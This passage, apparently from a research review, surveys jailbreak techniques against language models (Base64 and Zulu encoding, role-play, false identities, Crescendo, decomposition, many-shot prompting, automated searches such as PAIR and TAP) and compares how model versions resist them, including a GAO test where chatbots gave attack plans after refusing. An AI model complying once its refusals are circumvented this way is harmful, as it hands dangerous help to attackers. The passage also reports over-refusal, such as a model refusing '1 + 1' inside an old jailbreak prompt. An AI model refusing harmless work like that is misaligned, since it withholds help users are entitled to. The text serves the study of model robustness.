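OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the order as a procedure. Start with every possible reply and go down the levels from system to tool. At each level, keep only the replies that also satisfy that level's instructions. If that would leave none, skip the level:

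replies allowed after a level = replies allowed before it ∩ replies that satisfy it, unless the result is empty

The chain's rule excludes every reply that reveals the sauce recipe. The model can still follow a customer's request for Spanish, because many of the remaining replies are in Spanish, but a request for the recipe has no effect because none of them contain it. If a customer asks for both in one message, the rule read literally would discard the request for Spanish too, though it is meant to discard only the request for the recipe.

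Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, used this order to train GPT-5-Mini further. During training, another model writes a message that conflicts with a higher instruction, tries it on the current state of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it within a fixed budget. The tasks are easy, such as not revealing a number, so that a short program can check the reply and the model fails only if it obeys the wrong instruction. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses programs, rather than a model, to produce the right and wrong replies. It pairs two instructions for processing text and has a program carry out each one.

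Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The result most relevant to refusals is that unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with safety rules in the system text, which make an unsafe request conflict with a higher-priority instruction. The training made ordinary conversation slightly worse, as the share of replies that beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

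The training set also includes harmless tasks that look forbidden, such as a request for a password labelled as not confidential in the system text. When the researchers left these out, the safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Without such examples, a model can do well on conflicts just by refusing more.

### Do models learn roles or just known attacks?

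Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly memorise attacks. They think a model may ignore a command in a web page because the command resembles ones from its training, without recognising that the text came from a web page. This matters when comparing versions, because a model that has memorised attacks will do well on old prompts and badly on new ones.

The results for GPT-5-Mini are partly evidence against this, because the further training also improved performance on attacks and kinds of task that it had not included, which memorising particular prompts would not explain. But the size of the improvement depended heavily on the test. On OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, let them revise their attempts and offered bounties for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the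 original model and 11.7% with the retrained one, although they made more attempts per task on the retrained model (about 52 against 33). Having the same model check its replies for violations reduced the figure to 7.1%.

The human attacks suggest that the model really improved but still had weaknesses, which the fixed set alone would not have revealed. The attacks don't show whether the model had become better at telling roles apart or had learned to recognise a wider range of attacks. Ye and colleagues propose checking this by using their probes to test whether a defence changes how the model represents roles. Only OpenAI could run this check on GPT-5-Mini, because no one else has the necessary access to the model's internals.

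### Requests in code and in rare languages

Encoded text can get past a refusal when the model can read the request but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form, a failure Wei and colleagues described as mismatched generalisation. The request might be written in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, or in a cipher, which replaces letters according to a rule. Unlike false markers, encoding doesn't depend on confusing the model about who is speaking.

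Languages that are rare in training data can have the same effect. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use Zulu as their example and attribute the weakness to too little safety training in such languages. A filter can decode Base64 with a few lines of code and then check the result, but it needs a classifier that understands Zulu to check a message in Zulu.

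Chu and colleagues sort 17 jailbreak methods into six groups by how they alter the original question, and put Base64 and Zulu together under obfuscation. Xu and colleagues instead class ciphers and multilingual prompts as attacks on flaws in particular models. This implies that the attacks' success should vary widely between models and could disappear when a developer corrects the flaw. Xu and colleagues also rate the variety of these prompts as low, with fewer than ten variants for any one request, and note that prompts with fixed patterns are easier to detect. A developer could therefore defend against a known cipher fairly thoroughly without improving how the model handles an unfamiliar one.

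### Three stages, and how to tell them apart

Mismatched generalisation suggests that a model might pass through three stages with any given code. At first it is too weak to decode the request. Later it can decode the request but doesn't recognise the harm. Finally it decodes the request and refuses. If the model can answer whatever it reads, the attack success rate is a product:

attack success rate = share of coded requests the model can read × share of those it answers

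The table gives invented figures for three versions of the cooking assistant, each tested with coded requests for the sauce recipe.

| Stage | Requests it can read | Of those, requests it answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to decode | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Decodes but doesn't recognise the harm | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Decodes and refuses | 99% | 5% | 5% |

The first and third versions have the same attack success rate for opposite reasons. To distinguish them, a tester can use the same code to ask for something permitted, such as a mayonnaise recipe. The first version will usually reply with nonsense and the third with a recipe. A version that also refuses the recipe request has probably learned to reject anything in code, which is over-refusal.

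The judge also needs a rule for replies that only decode the question. A model may translate the coded request into English without answering it, which shows only that it can read the code. Chu and colleagues count a reply as a success only if it adds something beyond a translation or rewording of the request, gives what the attacker asked for, and contains some of the requested content. GPT-4 applied these rules, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on about 95% of 640 replies.

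The best evidence for the move from the first stage to the second is still Wei and colleagues' comparison, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave unclear replies to encoded requests, while GPT-4 read them and often answered. The StruQ experiments test the first stage less directly. Their hidden command was harmless, so a model that didn't follow it more likely couldn't read it than refused. On the undefended Llama-7B, the command worked 66% of the time in Chinese and 50% in Spanish. On Mistral-7B, it worked 96% of the time in Chinese and 92% in Spanish, but it never worked on either model in Base64.

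This is what we would expect from small models that can read common languages but not Base64. But the Base64 test also differed in another way. Chen and colleagues translated only the command into Chinese and Spanish, but encoded both the command and the false markers around it in Base64. The Base64 attack may have failed because the models no longer recognized the markers. The paper doesn't explain the result.

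The cipher results from Xu and colleagues fit the three stages only if ability and refusal training can develop separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo could be at the first stage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the second and o1-mini at the third. But the small Mistral model, which complied most often, could presumably read the cipher and had little refusal training, so a model's size doesn't determine its stage.

Evidence for the third stage is weaker. Base64 attacks have become less effective across GPT versions, as the hypothesis predicts, but the same would happen if a filter screened prompts before they reached the model or if the model refused all encoded text. The description of the second stage may also be wrong. When unusual grammar got past refusals, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before, so a model might detect the harm in a coded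 request and still answer it. None of these studies tracked one family of models through all three stages while also checking whether each version could read the code.

If the hypothesis is right, a model can be at different stages for different codes. It might refuse requests in Base64, answer them in Zulu and fail to read a more difficult cipher. An upgrade that improves its reading could then introduce a weakness the previous version didn't have. If a tester dropped a cipher from the test set because the old cooking assistant replied with nonsense, they wouldn't find out whether the new version gives away the sauce recipe.

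## How do stories and multi-step requests get past a refusal?

Some techniques make a forbidden request's purpose look innocent, through fiction or a false claim about who is asking. A request for a short story, for example, doesn't look odd the way a message in Base64 does. Other techniques spread the request over many messages or place it after a long run of examples.

### Fiction and false identities

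In role-play, the user asks the model to write as a character. Suppose a customer asks the cooking assistant for a scene in which a cook at the chain teaches an apprentice to make the house sauce. The model has learned to fulfil requests for fiction, and a realistic scene would include quantities and steps. This is partly a case of competing objectives, because writing the scene well conflicts with withholding the recipe. It may also be mismatched generalisation, if all the refusal examples in training were direct requests.

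A filter that checks the customer's message may find only a request for a story. Checking the reply works better here, because the quantities are the same whether the assistant or a character gives them.

False claims are harder to check. A customer who claims to be the chain's head chef may send the same message the real chef would. A classifier can't distinguish identical messages, so it must either refuse the real chef or help the impostor. Checking the reply doesn't solve this, since the chef is allowed to have the recipe and the impostor isn't. The chain would need information from outside the conversation, such as a staff login.

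### Requests spread over many steps

Crescendo, a technique from 2024, starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden content in small steps. A customer might ask about the history of tomato sauces, then about what gives the chain's sauce its flavour, and then ask the assistant to make its answer more exact. At each step the model receives the whole conversation, and the new request goes only slightly beyond what it has already given. Its earlier replies work somewhat like the supplied openings that Qi and colleagues studied, because they make a helpful continuation more likely than a refusal. A filter that checks only the latest message may miss the attack, because that message can ask for more detail without mentioning sauce.

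Training may also prepare models poorly for long conversations. Xu and colleagues point out that safety training data consists mostly of short exchanges with a single request, so a long conversation can end up unlike anything the model learned to refuse.

Another technique, decomposition, needs no build-up and splits a task into parts that look harmless. The customer asks how much vinegar balances a kilo of tomatoes, then which spices suit that mixture, then how long to simmer it, and combines the answers at home. Each is an ordinary cooking question. If the customer asks each one in a new conversation, even a check on the whole conversation covers only one part.

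If a filter judges each part independently, the customer's chance of getting every answer is:

chance that all parts get through = (1 − chance of stopping one part)^(number of parts)

Suppose a filter stops 95% of plain requests for the recipe but only 2% of questions about parts of it. A customer who splits the request into ten such questions then has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of getting all ten answers.

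Many-shot prompting, also from 2024, puts everything into one long prompt. It works because language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. A customer could write hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant hands over other restaurants' recipes, then ask for the house sauce. Each exchange makes the model a little more likely to continue by giving away a recipe, and enough of them can outweigh its refusal training. A filter that checked the exchanges one at a time would let them all through, because talk about other sauces is permitted. But if the final question plainly asks for the house sauce, an input filter could block it even when the model would answer.

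### Do conversations work better than single prompts?

Xu and colleagues tried 13 techniques on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Only one technique was multi-turn, meaning it used a series of messages. It worked on 61% of requests on average, and on more than half of requests for eight of the ten models.

The fairest comparison is with a technique that uses a similar number of tokens, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites a single prompt. On a small Llama model, the multi-turn technique used about 82,000 tokens per request and rewriting used about 74,000. Rewriting worked on 50% of requests on average, and the multi-turn technique did better on seven of the ten models. Results varied widely by model. The multi-turn technique succeeded 53% of the time on o1-mini, compared with 16.5% for rewriting, but 25% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where rewriting succeeded 54.5% of the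 time.

A single-prompt technique that disguises a harmful request as part of another task, such as writing code, had the highest average success rate, at 67%. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model fully resists jailbreaks, since multi-turn and combined attacks still succeed more than half the time. That success rate holds for most of the models they tested, but on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the multi-turn technique worked 35.5% of the time. The disguised task worked 79.5% of the time on the same model.

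Benchmarks let researchers try the same conversations on many models. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 conversations of two to six user messages, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. An older collection, RedQueen, is larger, with 56,000 conversations, but it fits 1,400 requests into 40 templates, and only 656 of those requests are distinct. A model that has learned to recognise the 40 templates could therefore do well on RedQueen and badly elsewhere.

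To build MultiBreak, Song and colleagues trained models to write conversations, tested the conversations on a group of target models, and kept those that worked often enough. They rewrote borderline cases and retrained the writing models on the successful conversations. They compared the resulting set with four older ones on five small or low-cost models. Its attack success rate was up to 34.6% higher than the next-best set's on GPT-4.1-mini, and up to 54% higher on a small DeepSeek model. Models were much more vulnerable in conversations to some categories of request that had looked safe in single-message tests.

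The high rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the conversations. Their starting collection of 2,201 conversations, drawn mostly from earlier work, succeeded only 10.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The finished set contains conversations selected for success, and the two models that judged the final test had also helped select them. MultiBreak is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much a conversation adds to an attack.

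The test's messages are written in advance. If a new version of the cooking assistant gave an unexpected answer to the first question, the next message might no longer make sense, whereas a real customer would change what they asked next. A low score could mean that the new version's refusals are harder to get past, or only that its replies no longer fit the script.

### Four chatbots that refused and then helped

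Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, adjusted their messages as they went. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released to the public in November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a bomb scenario and two to an electrical grid scenario. Their prompts set off safeguards on all four, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and in under 12 hours each chatbot gave information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

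*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, gives more detail from the report. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They started with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a research organisation and academic studies. These failed on all four chatbots, so a test that stopped there would have recorded an attack success rate of zero. The investigators then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers, and these worked.

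GAO did not publish the techniques it used, but Anthropic's response suggests that false context was one of them. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the company did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Anthropic also said it could not verify GAO's findings.

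OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies and judged that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. Brinsa argues that this is how a conversation can fail as a whole while nearly every reply passes. Another possibility is that the three replies contained most of the harmful information. The standards also differed, since OpenAI applied its own policy and GAO asked whether someone could act on the plan.

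Four tests are too few to estimate how often such an attack would succeed. The investigators ran the experiment once per chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If each attempt had only a 47% chance of success, four successes out of four would still happen about one time in twenty (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). For any one chatbot, a single success is compatible with an even lower chance. The investigators also allowed themselves up to 24 working hours per chatbot, so the results apply to a patient attacker and not to someone who gives up after a few refusals.

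The results can't be used to rank the companies either. Each chatbot was tested on only one of the two scenarios, and GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. It also withheld details of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on the same versions. According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards, but the tests don't show whether the same approach would still work.

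How much the chatbots helped is also uncertain. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, and says the danger is how quickly the chatbots combined it into a plan, in hours rather than weeks or months. Mascaro reports that when the investigators consulted experts and visited sites, they found errors in some plans, including misplaced roads. Still, all four chatbots gave the investigators help after refusing earlier in the same test.

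### Why these techniques may last longer than encoding

A developer can block some encoded requests without affecting many customers. For example, almost nobody asks a cooking assistant about sauce in Base64, so an update could make it refuse everything in Base64. But plenty of people ask for stories, mention their jobs or ask a series of questions about ingredients. A rule broad enough to stop every jailbreak that takes one of these forms would also block many harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

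To stop half of the customers who split the recipe into ten partial questions, the filter would have to block about 6.7% of those questions, because 0.933^10 is about 0.5. If the filter can't distinguish these from ordinary cooking questions, it will also interrupt half of all harmless conversations that contain ten cooking questions.

The results from Xu and colleagues partly support the idea that multi-turn techniques last longer. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to the later o1-mini, the success rate of multilingual prompts fell from 68.5% to 2%, while that of the multi-turn technique fell from 70% to 53%. However, the success rate of persuasion prompts fell from 62.5% to 10%, although persuasion also resembles ordinary use. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a cipher worked more often than the multi-turn technique.

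Even a technique that looks innocent can stop working, because developers can train a model against particular stories or lines of persuasion, as Anthropic apparently did with harmful role-play before Claude v1.3. Multi-turn attacks may be harder to train against because the attacker can change direction after every reply and so avoid repeating a conversation the model has learned to refuse.

### Checking more than one message

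A filter that reads the whole conversation could detect a customer moving step by step towards the sauce recipe. A filter on the reply could detect the quantities in a story. Neither would help much against ten questions asked in ten separate conversations, each with an answer that is harmless on its own. Account monitoring might link those conversations, unless the customer used several accounts.

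Xu and colleagues measured how well five general defences worked against their 13 techniques on two small models, one from Mistral and one from the Llama family. They calculated the share of an attack's successes that each defence removed:

defence success rate = (attack success rate without the defence − attack success rate with it) ÷ attack success rate without it

The table gives the results for the multi-turn technique.

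| Defence | What it does | Successes removed, Mistral | Successes removed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system text | 15% | 62% |
| Llama Guard | Screens prompts with a separate classifier | 21% | 52% |
| Hidden State Guard | Screens prompts using a model's internal activity | 32% | 46% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the reply | 65% | 2% |
| CircuitBreaker | Trains the model further | 63% | 24% |

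None of the defences blocked more than 65% of the successful attacks. The attack worked 76% of the time on the Mistral model without a defence, and would still work about 27% of the time with the best one.

Hidden State Guard did far better against most single prompts. On both models, it cut the success rates of 11 of the other 12 techniques, including persuasion and the disguised task, by at least 96%. The exception was multilingual prompts, whose success rate fell by 20% on one model and 49% on the other. So a check on internal activity can often detect a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking prompt, but it is much less reliable when the purpose emerges over several messages. Hidden State Guard barely affected the models' accuracy on maths and logic problems, but those problems look nothing like a jailbreak, so this is weak evidence of how often it would block harmless requests from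 a novelist or a curious cook.

Aligner, the only one of the five that works on the finished reply, gave the least consistent results against the multi-turn technique. It also added about 30 seconds of delay, which few customers would accept from a cooking assistant.

Account monitoring can come too late. According to Brinsa, one company suspended GAO's covert account only after the testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, when the investigators already had the information. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

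## Do newer versions resist the same attacks better?

Newer versions of a model usually resist old handwritten jailbreaks better than their predecessors did. The gains are smaller and less consistent against programs that search for new prompts, and some new versions have done worse than their predecessors against these programs.

"The same attack" can mean the same prompts or the same method of finding prompts. Suppose a tester has 50 prompts that got last year's cooking assistant to reveal the house sauce recipe. Sending those prompts unchanged to this year's version is a fixed attack. The tester can also rerun the program that found the prompts, this time against the new version. This is an adaptive attack, because the program may find different prompts.

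### Handwritten prompts in 2023 and 2024

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made an early comparison, using 100 sensitive questions placed inside a widely shared role-play prompt to test the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate barely fell, from 100% to 96%.

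*Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2024) tested jailbreak prompts collected from the internet on three GPT-3.5 snapshots. The newest snapshot refused even to calculate "1 + 1" when the question was placed inside an old jailbreak prompt. It was apparently reacting to the prompt's familiar wording, since the question itself was harmless.

Chu and colleagues watched one such change as it happened. Every two weeks they tried a range of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the name GPT-3.5 switched to the January 2024 snapshot that February, the handwritten prompts and most of the encoded ones largely stopped working. Three automated methods stayed fairly steady:

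- GPTFuzz starts from handwritten templates and changes them at random, keeping the versions that work.
- PAIR has a second model rewrite a prompt repeatedly, using the target's replies.
- TAP also has a model rewrite prompts, but it explores several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones.

GPT-4 serves as a rough control because the name referred to the same snapshot throughout. Its results barely changed, apart from small declines for one handwritten prompt and for Base64. This makes it more likely that the drop on GPT-3.5 came from the new snapshot rather than from a change in how the researchers ran or judged the tests.

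Liu and colleagues' separate measurements of the old and new GPT-3.5 snapshots fit this account. The January 2024 snapshot refused 98% of plain requests, up from 71%. Under TAP, both snapshots refused 29%. Refusals rose from 14% to 25% under GPTFuzz and fell from 25% to 23% under PAIR. The two studies share several authors and a set of questions, so they don't confirm each other independently. But testing the new snapshot only with plain requests would have made it look much safer than it was against attacks that search for a working prompt.

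### Ten GPT snapshots

Liu and colleagues ran the three automated methods on ten GPT snapshots released between June 2023 and November 2024. They repeated each test three times and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The table shows the share of requests each snapshot refused, so a higher number means better resistance.

| Snapshot | Plain requests | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71% | 14% | 25% | 29% |
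| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 98% | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 54% | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91% | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85% | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69% | 14% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 54% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68% | 46% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 72% | 55% | 23% | 35% |

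Some of the figures for plain requests are low because models answer many of the milder questions without any jailbreak. The question set, which Chu and colleagues compiled from five companies' usage policies, covers political campaigning and undisclosed use of AI as well as malware and terrorism.

Within each family, most new snapshots refused more often than the one before. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 in January 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2024, which both refused less often under all three attack methods. GPT-4's drop was especially large under GPTFuzz, where refusals fell from 54% to 14%, below the level of the original GPT-4 snapshot.

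GPT-4o improved over its three snapshots, but under two of the methods it started far below GPT-4. Its first snapshot refused 11% of requests under PAIR, compared with 63% for the GPT-4 snapshot released a month earlier. Even the November 2024 snapshot refused only 23%, well below every GPT-4 snapshot, so a developer who switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and kept updating would still have had a model that was easier to break with PAIR.

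Oddly, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 54% of plain requests but 63% of those rewritten by TAP. The rewriting evidently made some requests look more suspicious, or changed them so much that the judge no longer counted the replies as harmful. Either way, a model can score well against an attack partly because the attack is poorly made.

It is also unclear how adaptive these attacks were. Liu and colleagues say that other models wrote the attacks first and the researchers then tried them on every version. But they also describe PAIR and TAP in the usual way, as using the target model's replies to improve the prompts. If the prompts were fixed, the gains in resistance may overstate how much harder later snapshots are to break. The falls in resistance are harder to dismiss, since even fixed prompts would have worked better on a newer model.

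### What else changed in the November 2023 snapshot

GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot was the most resistant to jailbreaks in its family, but it did badly on other tests. On one that involved classifying short passages as positive or negative, it got 19% right with ordinary instructions, compared with 87% for the June snapshot and 74% for the January one. When the researchers garbled the instructions slightly, it got 4% right, compared with 56% for June and 43% for January.

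Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so misjudging the passages can't be the snapshot's only problem. Liu and colleagues found that its replies often didn't follow the required answer format. In another test, models had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one. The November snapshot did worst of the three on general questions (55%, against 77% in June and 69% in January) and on dialogue, but not on summaries.

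Around the time of the November release, OpenAI announced new systems to enforce its usage policies. Liu and colleagues suspect that these systems made the model worse at other tasks, and they propose a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and coping with garbled input. To test this, they trained a small open model, Qwen2-7B, on about 20,000 safety examples. It then refused more often, both when asked plainly and under all three attack methods, but its performance fell on three of the five classification tests.

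This experiment shows that safety training can have such a side effect, but OpenAI has not published what it changed in the November snapshot, so the experiment can't establish that safety training caused that snapshot's problems. GPT-4's April 2024 snapshot is evidence against any simple trade-off, because it resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor and also did worst in its family on most of the classification tests.

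To save time, Liu and colleagues limited their weekly tests to classification, so those tests do not directly measure refusals. The fortnightly tests by Chu and colleagues are better evidence of how well jailbreaks worked during the same update.

### Llama and Qwen

For open models, the results depend heavily on which versions one compares. Liu and colleagues conclude that the Llama 3 models did much worse overall than earlier Llama models, but their comparison mixes base models with chat models.

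The base models' high scores may not reflect actual refusals. Liu and colleagues report that the base version of Llama 2 7B refused 89% of requests under PAIR, compared with 43% for the chat version. They also report that base models of every size and generation refused at least 96% of plain requests. A model that has never learned to refuse is more likely to have produced rambling or irrelevant text, which the judge would not have counted as harmful. The chat models are therefore better for comparing refusals.

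Llama 3 refused adversarial prompts more often than its predecessor in four of six comparisons. For the smaller model, refusals rose from 43% to 59% under PAIR and from 56% to 68% under TAP, but fell from 76% to 68% under GPTFuzz. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they rose from 43% to 50% under PAIR and slightly under GPTFuzz, but fell from 57% to 47% under TAP. The larger model also refused fewer harmful requests when no attack was used, 91% compared with its predecessor's 100%.

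Chu and colleagues tested three generations of the small Llama chat model with many more techniques, and ran each search separately on each model. This table gives attack success rates, so lower numbers mean better resistance.

| Technique | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Handwritten prompts (average of three) | 16% | 1% | 0% |
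| Base64 | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| GPTFuzz | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |

The handwritten prompts were weak to begin with, and by Llama 3 they worked far less often than asking directly, so the prompts themselves were setting off refusals. TAP's success rate hardly changed over three generations, and PAIR's fell only a little. GPTFuzz, which needs handwritten templates to start from, had a larger drop than either.

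Translating requests into Zulu is the exception among the older techniques, because its success rate more than doubled. Mismatched generalisation would explain this if the newer models improved at Zulu faster than they learned to refuse in it. But requests in Zulu still succeeded less often than plain ones in English, so an attacker would have gained nothing on average by translating them. The rise may only mean that the later models could give usable answers in Zulu to questions they would have answered anyway.

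The two studies also disagree about how attack success changed from Llama 2 to Llama 3. For GPTFuzz, Chu and colleagues found that it fell by ten percentage points, while the refusal rates from Liu and colleagues imply that it rose by about eight. For TAP, Chu and colleagues found a small rise and Liu and colleagues a clear fall. Since similar teams using the same methods and questions can find changes in opposite directions, a difference of ten points between two versions is weak evidence that either is safer.

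Alibaba's Qwen models show no single trend. Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of the smallest models (7 to 8 billion parameters) refused more often, both when asked plainly and under attack. At 32 billion parameters, the newest version, Qwen3, refused plain requests best but did worse than its predecessors under automated attacks. At 72 billion, newer versions refused plain requests at very high rates but resisted automated attacks no better than older ones. At the two larger sizes, testing only with plain requests would have given the wrong idea of how well the model resists attacks.

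### Fixed attacks on newer models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest report of steady progress. It applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and this trend was clearest within a single family.

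They counted an attack as successful only if the model understood what the attacker wanted and answered completely, so willing but empty replies did not inflate the figures. They also found that small models sometimes resisted because they couldn't follow a complicated prompt. Newer models are more capable, so some attacks should have worked better on them, which makes the overall decline in successful attacks more impressive.

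However, Huang and colleagues tested the newest models with prompts tuned to other models. For fairness and to save money, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini whenever a method needed a model to generate its prompts. Even PAIR, which normally adapts its prompts to the model under attack, would then have adapted them to one of those two. The results are good evidence that existing prompts work less well on newer models, but they don't show how well prompts tuned to the newer models would have worked.

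Fixed prompts don't always lose their effect, though. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and later their successors with the same 726 adversarial prompts. Professional testers wrote the prompts, and people rated the replies. Attack success rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell modestly for the Pixtral and Qwen models. Prompts written for a study are less likely than famous internet jailbreaks to have been among those a developer trained the next version to refuse. The study was the source of reports in February 2026 that newer multimodal models had become less safe.

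A published jailbreak can still work after a model is upgraded. In May 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported that a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. This shows that the developer had not fixed a publicly known vulnerability, but one prompt is not enough to show whether the new model was better or worse overall at resisting attacks.

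### Fable 5.1 and persuasion

The most detailed evidence that a recent version does worse comes from tests of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Opus is a separate line of models, so the relevant comparison is between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

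All three models faced two techniques, TAP and a single persuasive rewrite of each request. Five models from different companies judged every apparent success, which counted only if at least four rated the reply harmful. The combined attack success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
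| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under TAP, much of the difference between the two Fable models comes from how often they replied. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of attempts, and Fable 5.1 gave none to 24%. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, the attack success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, which are closer than the 5.0% and 8.8% across all attempts. A classifier may well have caused the empty replies, in which case part of the change would be in the filters and not in the trained refusals.

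The adjusted figures may mislead, however, because Fable 5 may have returned nothing to the prompts most likely to succeed. The remaining prompts would then be easier to resist than the set Fable 5.1 answered. An attacker who gets no reply has also still failed, so the first row of the table is the better measure of how well the whole service resists TAP. The adjusted row is more useful for working out where the weakness lies.

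For persuasion, no such adjustment removes the difference. Successes rose from 33 to 597 out of the same 7,826 requests, far too large a change to be chance. Against Fable 5.1, one persuasive message worked almost as often as a whole TAP search.

The main doubt is that the attacker model changed. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer model to write the attacks, because the original was no longer the strongest available. Both attackers were Qwen models of similar size with their refusals removed, but the newer one may simply have written better prompts. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have improved both techniques about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than TAP.

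That argument is not conclusive. The success of a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes it, while TAP can recover from a poor first attempt, so a better writer might help persuasion much more than it helps TAP. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so and defends only the direction of the change.

The child safety results also make it less likely that a stronger attacker explains all of the differences between versions. TAP succeeded on 10.2% of child safety requests against Fable 5 but only 5.5% against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, so Anthropic had probably improved something there. The newer model was much weaker in other areas. On requests about crime and economic harm, persuasion worked 0.5% of the time against Fable 5 and 15.7% against Fable 5.1.

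The ranking also depends partly on how many judges must agree. Fable 5 was the most resistant model under every rule Franco tried, from one judge to all five. But when two judges were enough, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1, at 9.91% compared with 9.75%. The finding that Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Fable 5 is therefore firmer than the finding that it was easier to break than Opus 4.8.

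### Which techniques fade, and how often newer versions are worse

Attacks that change every request in the same way have lost the most effectiveness. Franco also tried six of these on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, including Base64, ciphers, role-play and splitting the request into pieces. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, they worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco did not test them on Fable 5.1, so it is unknown whether that model is as resistant.

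The effectiveness of attacks in rare languages is less predictable. Prompts in Zulu became more effective over three generations of Llama, while multilingual prompts became less effective across the OpenAI models that Xu and colleagues tested. Persuasion also became less effective across those OpenAI models, but it was much more effective against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5.

Automated searches have held up best against newer models. PAIR and TAP worked on more than 40% of requests to all three generations of Llama, and Franco found that TAP still worked on roughly one in ten of the attempts that recent Claude models answered. These percentages come from different requests and judges, so they don't show that Claude is four times as resistant as Llama. In both cases, though, the searches kept finding prompts that worked on models where fixed changes to a request, such as ciphers, no longer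 did. One likely reason is the variety of their prompts. Xu and colleagues estimate that PAIR and TAP can produce more than 100 distinct versions of a request, far more than a cipher can.

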